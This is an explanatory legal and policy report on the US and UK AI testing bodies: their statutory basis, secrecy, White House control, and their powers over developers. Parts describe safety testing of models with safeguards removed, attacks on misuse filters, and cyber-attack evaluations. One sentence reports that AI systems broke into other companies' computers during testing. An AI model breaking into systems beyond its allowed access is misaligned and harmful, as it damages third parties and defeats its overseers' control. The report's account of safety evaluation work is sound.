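NIST has a minor role in the order. The lead agencies had to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, but the order does not mention the testing centre. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official both sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that independent federally funded research centres assess the standards. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and the paper proposes that NIST publish some.

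### The unpublished framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official announced that the administration had settled the details of voluntary tests of AI models' hacking abilities (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers during testing. The official did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results. The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

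CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request documents from a federal agency. It received 132 pages that month, but officials had blanked out nearly all of the text, as Marcus showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

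The administration reached an agreement with the group in September but later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director sent the refusal in a letter. Outsiders therefore cannot check what the government asks of participating companies or what it promises them in return.

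The framework is not a regulation in law, although Marcus argues that Trump is regulating AI in secret while claiming to oppose regulation. The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to publish general rules in the Federal Register, and the government cannot penalise someone under an unpublished rule they did not know about. A company whose staff attended a White House briefing might know the terms, but the government would still need a statute to enforce them. Marcus's argument is stronger in practice, because a developer deciding whether to volunteer knows that the same administration has used export controls against a competitor.

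### How the White House took a larger part in running the centre

The White House began to intervene in the centre's management before Trump signed the June order. In April 2026 it removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer.

At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage the centre jointly with the Commerce Department. They were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official told The Information about the invitation, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeated the account in October. In May the department took down a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation.

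On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Cairncross had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the new executive order (Amrith Ramkumar, "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow"). The centre could still test models and work with other agencies, according to Gizmodo's summary. Some officials complained that Trump had given a new group work that the centre was already doing.

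Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that its reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid insecure models. Budd supported the NSA's new role and wanted the two bodies to work together.

The halt was only partial. NIST's website has the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the *Journal*'s report, and in November the centre issued draft guidance for public comment. ABC News reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. Officials may have blocked reports on American models while allowing some on Chinese ones, which would be consistent with both the GLM-5.2 assessment and ABC's report,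 but the government has not published the instruction.

In October, Reuters cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three unnamed senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that people at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither report confirms that anyone had formally transferred.

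Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought a closer link to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House was already dealing directly with developers on testing. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

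If the centre's staff moved to the White House, NIST's legal powers would stay with the Commerce Secretary, because Congress gave them to the Secretary, acting through NIST's director. An agreement that relied on those powers would still need the department's authority. The centre would also not gain any power to compel developers, because the offices that Kratsios and Cairncross lead exist to advise the president and coordinate agencies.

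### What a statute would have prevented

If Congress had established the centre within NIST and listed its functions, the Secretary could not have closed it or given those functions to another agency without new legislation. The Secretary could still have changed its emphasis. For example, a list that included both biological and cyber risks would not by itself have stopped the Secretary from assigning nearly all the staff to cyber risks.

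A statute would also have fixed the centre's legal name, although the government might still have used another one in public. For example, Congress named the Department of Defense by statute, so Trump's order of September 2025 made "Department of War" a secondary title.

NIST may publish technical data, but in general it does not have to. A statute would have kept the reports public only if it had required publication. If Congress had written that the centre "shall" publish each evaluation within, say, 60 days, the reported instruction of June 2026 would have been unlawful, except for classified information and other material that the law protects. Even then, a researcher who only wanted to read the results might not have been able to sue. Congress would have had to enforce the duty through hearings and the budget.

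Ordinary legislation would have done less to limit the White House's role. The president supervises the executive branch, and departments have legal ways to lend staff to White House offices. Congress could forbid NIST to spend money on such loans, or try to protect the centre's director from dismissal. Protecting the director carries some legal risk, because in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the head of the federal consumer-finance regulator. Congress has more freedom to protect junior officials, and a director who answers to the head of NIST might count as one. Even a protected director, however, would normally have to follow lawful instructions.

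H.R. 8516 would establish the centre "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress could create it permanently and then give it almost no money.

Transformer argues that putting the centre into law would help insulate it from political influence. This would make the centre harder to close, but would not make other officials act on its findings. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company had to take it offline, and the centre's director reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. According to Transformer, the centre's evaluations had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a contest between the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A statute that only gave the centre a permanent place in NIST would have left that decision with the same people.

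## On what legal basis does the UK AI Security Institute exist?

No Act of Parliament created AISI or lists what it may do. In law AISI is part of a government department, so it has only the powers of that department's minister. Ministers can pay for staff, test models and publish the results largely under their common-law powers, with money that Parliament votes each year. They can therefore reorganise AISI even more easily than the Commerce Secretary can reorganise NIST's testing centre, which can rely on the functions that Congress gave NIST.

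### What a directorate is in law

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate, which is a division of a government department. It has no legal identity separate from its minister and the Crown, the legal name for central government, so it cannot own a computer, employ an engineer or sign a contract in its own right. It resembles a company in having directors, a chair and an advisory board, and according to its own page, its founders designed it "like a startup in the government".

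AISI's senior titles carry no legal powers either. In September 2026 Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, agreed to become its vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The vice-chair gives strategic advice, which the minister may ignore, whereas a company's directors vote on decisions that bind the company.

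The rule that officials act in the minister's name comes from *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). The wartime government had taken over a food company's factory under a notice signed by a civil servant, and the company complained that the minister had never considered the matter personally. The Court of Appeal held that ministers have too many duties to perform them all in person, so an official's decision is legally the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it.

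Under the Carltona principle, an agreement between AISI's director and a developer on how to test a model is legally the minister's agreement. The principle gives officials no extra powers, so the director cannot demand anything the minister could not.

When a company lends AISI a model under a contract, the other party is the minister or the Crown. If AISI's staff leaked the company's secrets, the company would sue the department, as the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 allows. AISI's arrangements with other ministries are not contracts, because the Crown cannot make a contract with itself. AISI and the Home Office can write down the terms of their joint research on crime, but no court would enforce them.

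The table compares a directorate with three other common forms of public body. The UK government often counts executive agencies as "arm's-length bodies", but here the term covers only bodies with their own legal identity.

| Form | Example | Separate legal person? | Whose decisions are they? | Who can close it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directorate | AISI | No | The minister's | The minister |
| Executive agency | Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency | No | The minister's, though a chief executive manages the work | The minister |
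| Arm's-length body | Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Yes | Its own board's | Parliament, or a minister using a power in its founding Act |
| Statutory regulator | Ofcom, the communications regulator | Yes | Its own board's | Parliament |

A founding Act can protect a public body from closure by ministers. The 2022 Act that created ARIA, which funds high-risk research, lets ministers dissolve it by regulations only after its first ten years. Closing it before 2032 would require another Act of Parliament.

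AISI could use compulsory powers without changing its legal form as a directorate, if Parliament gave those powers to its minister. The Investment Security Unit already works this way. It is also part of a department, and the prime minister moved it from the Cabinet Office to the business department in July 2026, according to a UK government fact sheet. Its officials handle cases in which a minister can block a takeover on security grounds under the National Security and Investment Act 2021.

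### What ministers can do without a statute

Judges and officials agree that ministers can do some things without a statute, such as signing a contract for office space, but they disagree about whether ministers can do everything a private person can.

The broad view is usually called the "Ram doctrine", after Sir Granville Ram, the government's chief legislative drafter in 1945. Ram advised that a minister could exercise any power the Crown had unless a statute prevented it. Officials later cited the doctrine to support the claim that a minister may do anything a private person may do.

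The Court of Appeal accepted something close to that claim in *R v Secretary of State for Health, ex parte C* (2000). The health department kept a list of people whose suitability for work with children was in doubt, and employers could check it before hiring. No statute authorised the list. A man named on it sued and lost, because a private person could also have kept such a list. He could still challenge the fairness of how the department used it.

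In *R (Shrewsbury and Atcham Borough Council) v Secretary of State* (2008), the same court considered the question again. The government had invited English councils to propose replacing two layers of local government with one, and had started assessing the proposals before Parliament passed the Act that would put them into effect. Two borough councils that faced abolition argued that ministers had no power to begin the process before then.

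The councils lost, but the judges disagreed about the reasons. Lord Justice Carnwath followed the 2000 decision because it bound him, but he doubted that a minister is like a private person. He would have limited these powers to acts for the public benefit and for recognisably governmental purposes. Lord Justice Richards thought adding such limits was unnecessary and unwise.

The Supreme Court left the dispute open in *R (New London College) v Home Secretary* (2013). The Home Office had withdrawn the college's licence to sponsor foreign students for visas, and the college argued that no statute authorised the licensing scheme. Lord Sumption found enough authority in the immigration legislation, so he did not have to decide how far the common-law powers reach. But he questioned whether the comparison with a private person suits governmental action, as opposed to managerial acts such as making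 contracts and hiring staff. He also pointed out that colleges did not have to take part in the scheme.

Earlier that year the House of Lords Constitution Committee had criticised the Ram doctrine in *The Pre-emption of Parliament*, a report on ministers who act before Parliament has passed the relevant law. The committee concluded that the phrase described the law inaccurately and that the government should stop using it. Unlike a private person, a minister who acts unfairly or on a whim can lose in court for doing so.

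AISI's work is probably lawful on any of these views, although some parts of it have firmer support than others.

**Hiring** has the most secure legal basis of AISI's activities. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 gives ministers the power to manage the civil service, including by making appointments, so AISI does not need common law powers to recruit civil servants. It may still need those powers to bring in contractors or borrow staff from companies.

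Private researchers test AI models every day, downloading open-weight models, buying access to closed ones and probing both for weaknesses. AISI can do the same, and can accept a developer's offer of earlier or deeper access. Its tests would also meet Lord Justice Carnwath's stricter standard, because checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon clearly serves a public purpose.

Publishing a critical report on a named company's model is closer to the governmental action that worried Lord Sumption, since readers will treat the report as an official verdict. A court would probably still allow it, as the Court of Appeal allowed the health department's list. Defamation and confidentiality law would apply to the report as they would to a newspaper article.

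Even the broadest version of the Ram doctrine gives a minister no power to compel a developer to hand over a model, because private people have no general right to give each other orders. A researcher who wants to examine an unreleased model has to ask for it, and one who breaks into the developer's servers commits an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

A minister cannot avoid this limit by getting a company to agree to an order. After the First World War, the official in charge of food supplies would license a dairy company to buy milk in certain areas only if it paid him twopence a gallon. The company agreed, then refused to pay. In *Attorney General v Wilts United Dairies* (1921), the Court of Appeal held that the charge was a tax, which needed Parliament's authority, and that the company's consent made no difference. If a minister made developers pay for AISI's tests as a condition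 of selling their models, the charge would fail for the same reason, and the condition itself would also need a statute.

### Parliament's authority for the money

A minister with the power to run a laboratory still needs Parliament's permission to pay for it. The Treasury presents an Estimate for each department, which sets out a sum of money and what the department may spend it on, known as the ambit. The House of Commons approves the Estimates, and Parliament then turns them into law in a Supply and Appropriation Act. It normally passes one such Act around March and another in the summer.

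In November 2026 the government announced another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Departments can spend that money only within sums that Parliament has voted, because the Budget does not replace that procedure.

*Managing Public Money*, the Treasury's rulebook for departments, adds a second condition. A significant, lasting new service should normally have its own statute as well as being covered by the annual Acts. The rule dates from a 1932 agreement between the Treasury and the Commons Public Accounts Committee, which did not want departments to set up permanent services through votes that MPs barely debate.

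The rulebook exempts routine administration, such as salaries and rent, and initiatives that last no more than two years. It also exempts services below a cost limit, which for many years was £1.75 million a year.

AISI is too expensive and too permanent for the last two. Its budget of £66 million a year is about 38 times the limit for a cheap service. In AISI's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described it as "a new institution established for the long-term" and promised annual funding for the rest of the decade, as long as AISI could show that it still needed the money. The government could argue that AISI's costs are routine because they are mostly salaries and contracts, but that argument would exempt almost any public service.

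Breaking the Treasury's rule would not by itself make the spending unlawful, because a Supply and Appropriation Act is an Act of Parliament and gives legal authority for spending within its terms. The rule is about proper conduct towards Parliament. A department's top civil servant, who is personally responsible for its accounts, should refuse to approve improper spending unless the minister gives a written direction.

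Section 5 of the Science and Technology Act 1965 may already give AISI the statutory basis it needs. It lets the Secretary of State pay for scientific research and for spreading its results, and the Act defines research broadly enough to include technology and the social sciences. Measuring whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, or how far it can change people's political views, fits that description, as do AISI's grants to outside researchers.

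Some of AISI's newer tasks are harder to classify as research. In October 2026 it was working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how the government should respond to incidents involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In November the prime minister said AISI would publish details of new international standards for the G20 countries to discuss. Such work draws on research, but a strict reader might call it emergency planning or diplomacy.

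A minister who relies on the 1965 Act must keep to research and its uses, or find other authority for the rest, because a court could rule the spending unlawful. In the Pergau Dam case of 1994, the High Court ruled that the foreign secretary had unlawfully spent aid money on a Malaysian dam, because the project was too uneconomic to count as development under the Overseas Development and Co-operation Act 1980.

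The documents on AISI's founding and budget do not show which legal authority ministers rely on. The founding paper names no Act. It says AISI's money will come from the government's research and development spending, which is consistent with ministers using the 1965 Act but does not prove that they do.

The ambit in the department's Estimates describes what the money is for but does not usually cite an Act for each activity. Departments are also supposed to list any service that has no authority except the annual Acts. If AISI is on that list, ministers claim no other statute for it. If it is not, they presumably rely on another Act, most likely the 1965 Act.

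### Which department AISI belongs to now

AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, although its website still named the old science department in late November 2026.

The government of the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that department's break-up in a written statement to Parliament on 21 July. *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (Markson, 2026) reported that the changes were to take practical effect the same day "where possible". On 24 July, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* identified AISI's new home more precisely as the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two announcements are compatible because this new office combines the prime minister's staff at No. 10 with the core functions of the Cabinet Office.

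The transfer took longer in practice. Koopman (2026) reports in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that three ministers confirmed in a September letter that AISI would move to the new office, but some of the old department's staff were still waiting to hear where they would work. By 13 October, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, was giving evidence to MPs alongside the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, its top civil servant, according to the witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026).

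The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade also appears on official pages about AI because the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works for both departments, and because the business department took over AI growth, investment and infrastructure. That may well include the public supercomputers on which AISI has priority. If so, AISI would depend on another minister's department for much of its computing power.

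### Moving, renaming or closing it

A prime minister can redistribute work among departments without an Act of Parliament. When the work includes powers that a statute gives to a named minister, the government normally transfers them through secondary legislation, using an order under the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975. AISI has no statutory powers of its own, so there was little to transfer. Such an order can also move contracts and property from one minister to another without each contracting company's agreement.

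The move raises a technical question about spending power, because the 1965 Act gives that power to "the Secretary of State" and the minister for the Cabinet Office often does not hold that rank. In law, any Secretary of State can normally use a power given in those words. Louise Haigh, who took the job in July, is also First Secretary of State, according to the UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), so she can probably use the Act. A successor who is not a Secretary of State might need a transfer order or another source of authority.

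Responsibilities can move again just as quickly. In October 2025 the then prime minister gave the Cabinet Office overall responsibility for a new digital identity scheme, in a statement that took effect immediately (UK Parliament's *Machinery of Government* (2025)). Nine months later Burnham moved digital identity policy to the culture department.

Ministers can also give AISI new work, as Peter Kyle did when he renamed it in February 2025. In a letter that month to the chair of the science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. On the same day, he told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025) that a new team at the Institute would study criminal misuse.

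A minister could close AISI in much the same way. The department would have to find its staff other jobs or make them redundant, and honour or end its contracts. The founding paper said the institute's predecessor would become a "permanent feature of the AI ecosystem", but a general statement of policy does not bind later ministers. Courts sometimes hold the government to a clear promise made to particular people, but this statement is probably too vague.

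The main obstacles are practical and political. The Institute for Government, a think tank, argued that the science department had only just recovered from the disruption of its creation in 2023 when Burnham broke it up, and that moving its work would cause more uncertainty and loss of focus. Closing AISI would also be awkward for a prime minister who has offered its expertise to other countries.

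### Who holds it to account

Ministers answer to Parliament for AISI's work. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to MPs in October 2026, reported on the government's plans for AI risks and AISI's part in them. On 30 November Burnham took questions on AI from the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other Commons committees. He also announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

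AISI's directors had written to Burnham the day before about the growing risks, and he asked them to publish the letter. No statute gives AISI a right to publish such a warning against a minister's wishes. Its officials can advise in private that the public should know, but the minister decides whether to publish it.

Select committees of MPs can question ministers and officials and publish what they find, but their recommendations are not binding. Civil servants who appear before them speak on the minister's behalf, under Cabinet Office guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules, so a committee that asks AISI's director about policy can expect to hear the government's position.

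The break-up of the science department also complicated the committees' work. In September the Commons was due to limit the science committee's official remit to the Government Office for Science, a small advisory office, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, had written to Narayan that month to ask whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The Cabinet Office traditionally answers to a different committee, on public administration and the constitution.

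The business committee has nevertheless taken the lead, although it formally oversees the business department, not the Cabinet Office. It opened a long-term inquiry into AI in October. Its chair, Liam Byrne, said senior officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act" (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). In November the committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among the gaps in British law. By convention the government replies to such a report within two months, but it does not have to accept the recommendations.

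Judicial review lets a court decide whether a minister acted lawfully, fairly and rationally. Because AISI is not a legal person, the claimant sues the minister. The claim must normally start within three months. The court can cancel an unlawful decision, but it does not replace the minister's judgement with its own.

If AISI planned to report that a company's safeguards were useless, and refused to let the company see or answer the findings first, the company could argue that this was unfair. A campaign group that wanted AISI to test a particular model would have a much weaker case, because no statute requires AISI to test anything.

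**Freedom of information law** covers AISI because AISI is part of a government department. Anyone can ask for documents AISI holds, such as its agreements with developers, and the department must normally reply within 20 working days. It can withhold material for several reasons, including that disclosure would harm national security or commercial interests, or that a company supplied the information in confidence. These exemptions probably cover much of what AISI learns from its tests. A requester can complain about a refusal to the Information Commissioner, who can order disclosure, and either side can then appeal to a tribunal.

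A founding statute would not necessarily make AISI more open. When Parliament set up ARIA, it left the agency outside the Freedom of Information Act after ministers argued that handling requests would burden a small organisation.

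## What can each body ask of a developer, and what happens if the developer refuses?

CAISI and AISI can ask a developer for almost anything, including an unreleased model, a copy with the safeguards switched off, internal documents and fixes for the flaws they find. The developer can lawfully refuse, and neither body can punish it for doing so. The leading American companies have usually agreed since 2024. The best-known exception came in September 2026, when Anthropic launched a model that AISI had not tested and the White House reportedly wanted American agencies to test new models first.

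### What the testers ask for

The fullest accounts come from two companies that agreed. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

The basic request is for early access. Before launching ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, OpenAI let the American centre study it. The centre then attacked the released version. Anthropic gave both bodies several early versions of the filters that block attempts to misuse its Claude models. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

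Both bodies also want models without their usual protections. A protected model may refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen, which shows the tester that the refusal works but not whether the model could have given the answer. OpenAI gave AISI "helpful-only" versions, which lack some of the guardrails, and switched off individual defences so that AISI could test the parts separately. Anthropic supplied models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. NIST reports that developers "frequently" give the American centre models with protections removed.

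Testers who know how a defence works find its weak points faster, so they ask for documents too. Anthropic gave them the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and detailed rules on what Claude should refuse. It also showed them the scores its filters assigned to their attacks. OpenAI let AISI read the reasoning of the internal models that monitor for misuse.

Finally, the testers want the developer to fix the flaws they find. In 2025 the centre discovered two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports that year. Some led to product changes and others to retrained filters. After one attack on Anthropic's filters, the company redesigned the defence instead of fixing only the flaw that attack exposed.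 NIST calls such changes "voluntary product improvements", and a developer that disagrees with a finding can leave its product unchanged.

### Signing an agreement

Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, enacted in 1986, a federal agency can let its laboratory directors sign cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) with companies. Both the laboratory and the company may contribute staff, equipment and services, but only the company may contribute money. The research must fit the laboratory's mission, a condition CAISI can easily meet because NIST's functions include developing test methods. The section does not give NIST the power to make a company sign.

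The centre used a CRADA in March 2026 with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for studying private data without exposing it, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026). Its first agreements with developers were memoranda of understanding, a looser form than a CRADA, with Anthropic and OpenAI (Campus Technology, *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2024). In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement cites no statute for these agreements, but NIST could rely on section 3710a or on its general power to make research agreements.

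In Britain the minister can sign a contract under common-law powers. AISI also uses memoranda of understanding, such as its research memorandum with Google DeepMind. English courts normally treat an agreement between businesses as binding unless the parties state that they do not mean it to be. In *Rose and Frank Co v J R Crompton and Bros* (1925), British paper manufacturers and their American distributor had written that their arrangement was not a legal agreement. The manufacturers ended it without the notice they had promised, and the House of Lords held that the distributor could not enforce the arrangement. If a developer signed a memorandum with similar wording and then withheld its next model, AISI could not sue for breach of contract.

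### Asking many companies the same question

The US Paperwork Reduction Act requires a federal agency to get clearance from the White House budget office before it asks ten or more people or companies outside the federal government identical questions. This applies even when answering is voluntary.

If CAISI wanted to send 15 developers a questionnaire on how they test for biological risks, NIST would have to publish its plan and take comments for 60 days, then submit the questionnaire to the budget office and allow another 30 days for comment. This takes at least three months, and often much longer, unless the office agrees to treat the request as an emergency. Approval lasts up to three years.

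Sending the questionnaire to only nine companies might not avoid the rule. The budget office's regulations count everyone the agency asks within 12 months, and they presume that a survey of all or most of an industry reaches at least ten. Few companies build the most advanced models, so the presumption could apply even to a survey of six or seven of them.

Much of CAISSI's ordinary work falls outside the Act. When its staff write questions for one company's model, they are not putting identical questions to ten companies. The regulations also exempt facts that agency employees gather by direct observation, which should cover running tests on a model. General requests for public comment are exempt too, as long as the agency doesn't require people to supply specific information about themselves before it will consider their views. CAISSI's November 2026 request for comments on its draft guidance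 fits that exemption.

Britain has no equivalent statute. AISI could send the same questionnaire to 50 developers tomorrow, and all 50 could ignore it.

### Protecting what a developer hands over

A developer that lends the government an unprotected model and explains its defences is sharing material that a rival or a criminal would value. Under the US Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, a federal employee who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority faces up to a year in prison and must lose their job.

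A company cannot sue under that Act, but it can ask a court to stop a planned disclosure. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown*, the 1979 decision on the "housekeeping statute", Chrysler sued to stop the government from releasing reports about its workforce, and the Supreme Court held that judges could review the agency's decision to release them.

The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information from disclosure. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer therefore has good reason to get that assurance in writing.

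A CRADA gives more protection. Section 3710a forbids the laboratory to disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information obtained from its partner. It also lets the laboratory withhold the results of the joint research for up to five years if they would have been confidential had the company supplied them. This second rule is useful to developers because CAISI produces the test scores itself, and the ordinary exemption covers only information the government obtains from someone else.

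These rules mainly cover disclosure to outsiders. NIST says evaluators from across the US government may take part in the centre's tests, so what a developer tells a NIST scientist may also reach the defence department or an intelligence agency.

British law relies more on civil claims. A person who receives information in confidence can be liable for misusing it even without a contract. Under the usual test, from *Coco v A N Clark (Engineers) Ltd* (1969), the information must be confidential in nature, and the recipient must have received it in circumstances that implied a duty of confidence and used it without permission. A developer could seek damages from AISI's department for such misuse. In an ordinary civil claim, the developer could not get an injunction, because the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 rules out injunctions against the Crown. The court would instead declare the developer's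 rights and expect ministers to respect them.

Britain has no general offence of leaking company secrets to match the American one. The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to disclose a trade secret for the benefit of a foreign power, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. An AISI employee who told a British competitor about a model's weaknesses would more likely face dismissal and a lawsuit than prosecution. Under the UK's freedom of information law, the exemption for material supplied in confidence does not cover scores that AISI generates itself, so the department would need other grounds, such as commercial harm, to withhold them.

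Better software may reduce the need for trust. The centre and OpenMined are looking for ways to evaluate a model while the model, the test questions or the underlying data stay hidden from the other side.

### A developer says no

Suppose a company with offices in San Francisco and London has finished a closed model, whose trained parameters it will not publish, and plans to release it in six weeks. CAISI and AISI each ask for three weeks of access to the model, including a version without safeguards. The company declines both requests and gives no reason.

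CAISSI cannot fine a developer for refusing a request. NIST's director can sign subpoenas only in investigations of building failures, so that power does not cover a developer's refusal. No statute lets NIST delay a launch, and the June 2026 executive order expressly avoids creating a licensing requirement. A developer can also stay out of the voluntary testing framework that the White House completed in August. If a developer refuses, CAISSI can ask again, offer a shorter test or tell other agencies about the refusal.

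No UK statute lets the minister, or AISI on the minister's behalf, demand an unreleased model for testing. If a developer refused a request, AISI could announce the refusal unless it had promised confidentiality. Public criticism may be its best means of pressure, but the government has been reluctant to use it. When Anthropic withheld a model from AISI in September 2026, the Cabinet Office's spokesperson stressed AISI's close work with the company, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

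An earlier agreement might help the government, but probably not much. If the company had signed a binding contract to provide its models, the government could sue for breach. But it would struggle to prove a financial loss, and such agreements commonly let either side withdraw at short notice.

Once a developer releases a model, both bodies can buy access like any other customer. They can measure how well it writes software, answers questions about biology or solves hacking puzzles, and they can publish the results. But they must accept the terms of service, which commonly forbid bypassing safety features, and the developer can close the account of anyone who tries.

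AISI's work with OpenAI suggests how much this matters. OpenAI turned off its system for banning accounts while AISI attacked the safeguards. By the end of the project, AISI needed so many attempts to find a successful attack that OpenAI's monitoring would probably have caught an ordinary user and led to a ban. Testers with a customer account would also see only the protected model. If it refused a dangerous task, they could not tell whether it also lacked the skill, so their results could understate what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

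Waiting for the release does not always work either, because some developers now give their strongest models only to approved partners. If the company in this example did that, CAISI and AISI would have no public version to buy, and the refusal would still block their access after launch.

### Models that need no permission

The developer of an open-weight model cannot refuse testing, because the licence covers everyone, including governments. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran it on the centre's own cloud servers. CAISI did not use Z.ai's online service, so the company could not block the tests by suspending an account. To check their setup, CAISI's staff reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two standard tests. They warned that GLM-5.2 might behave differently on Z.ai's service, especially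 in tests of its safeguards.

The centre concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and its hacking ability resembled that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. On a test where models try to build attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, GLM-5.2 achieved 21% of the possible goals, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8 and 57% for Mythos Preview, two later Anthropic models.

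GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building such attacks without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did. The centre noted that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards altogether.

Even this assessment depended on voluntary access. To compare abilities fairly, the centre used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that are unavailable to the public and have some safeguards disabled. Without help from Anthropic and OpenAI, it could still have tested GLM-5.2, but it would have measured less accurately how far GLM-5.2 lagged behind their models.

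A body that tests an open-weight model without the developer's help must also wait until the model is released. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The centre finished its work on 8 July, and NIST published the findings on 17 July, according to its *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). By then the model had been available for a month, and neither government could have recalled the downloaded copies.

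The centre had evaluated another Chinese open-weight model in November 2025, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. AISI does similar work, and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking abilities that leading closed models had four to seven months earlier. That gap was smaller than the six to ten months it had measured for most of 2025. The two bodies also work together, as in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026).

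### The White House request of September 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners on 1 September 2026. The *Financial Times* reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that comparable American organisations had access and that Anthropic gave no public explanation. In April AISI had tested an earlier version, Mythos Preview, which was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

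A possible explanation is that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them, as Politico reported on 24 September. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official told Politico that the US government wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared the models with partners, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model.

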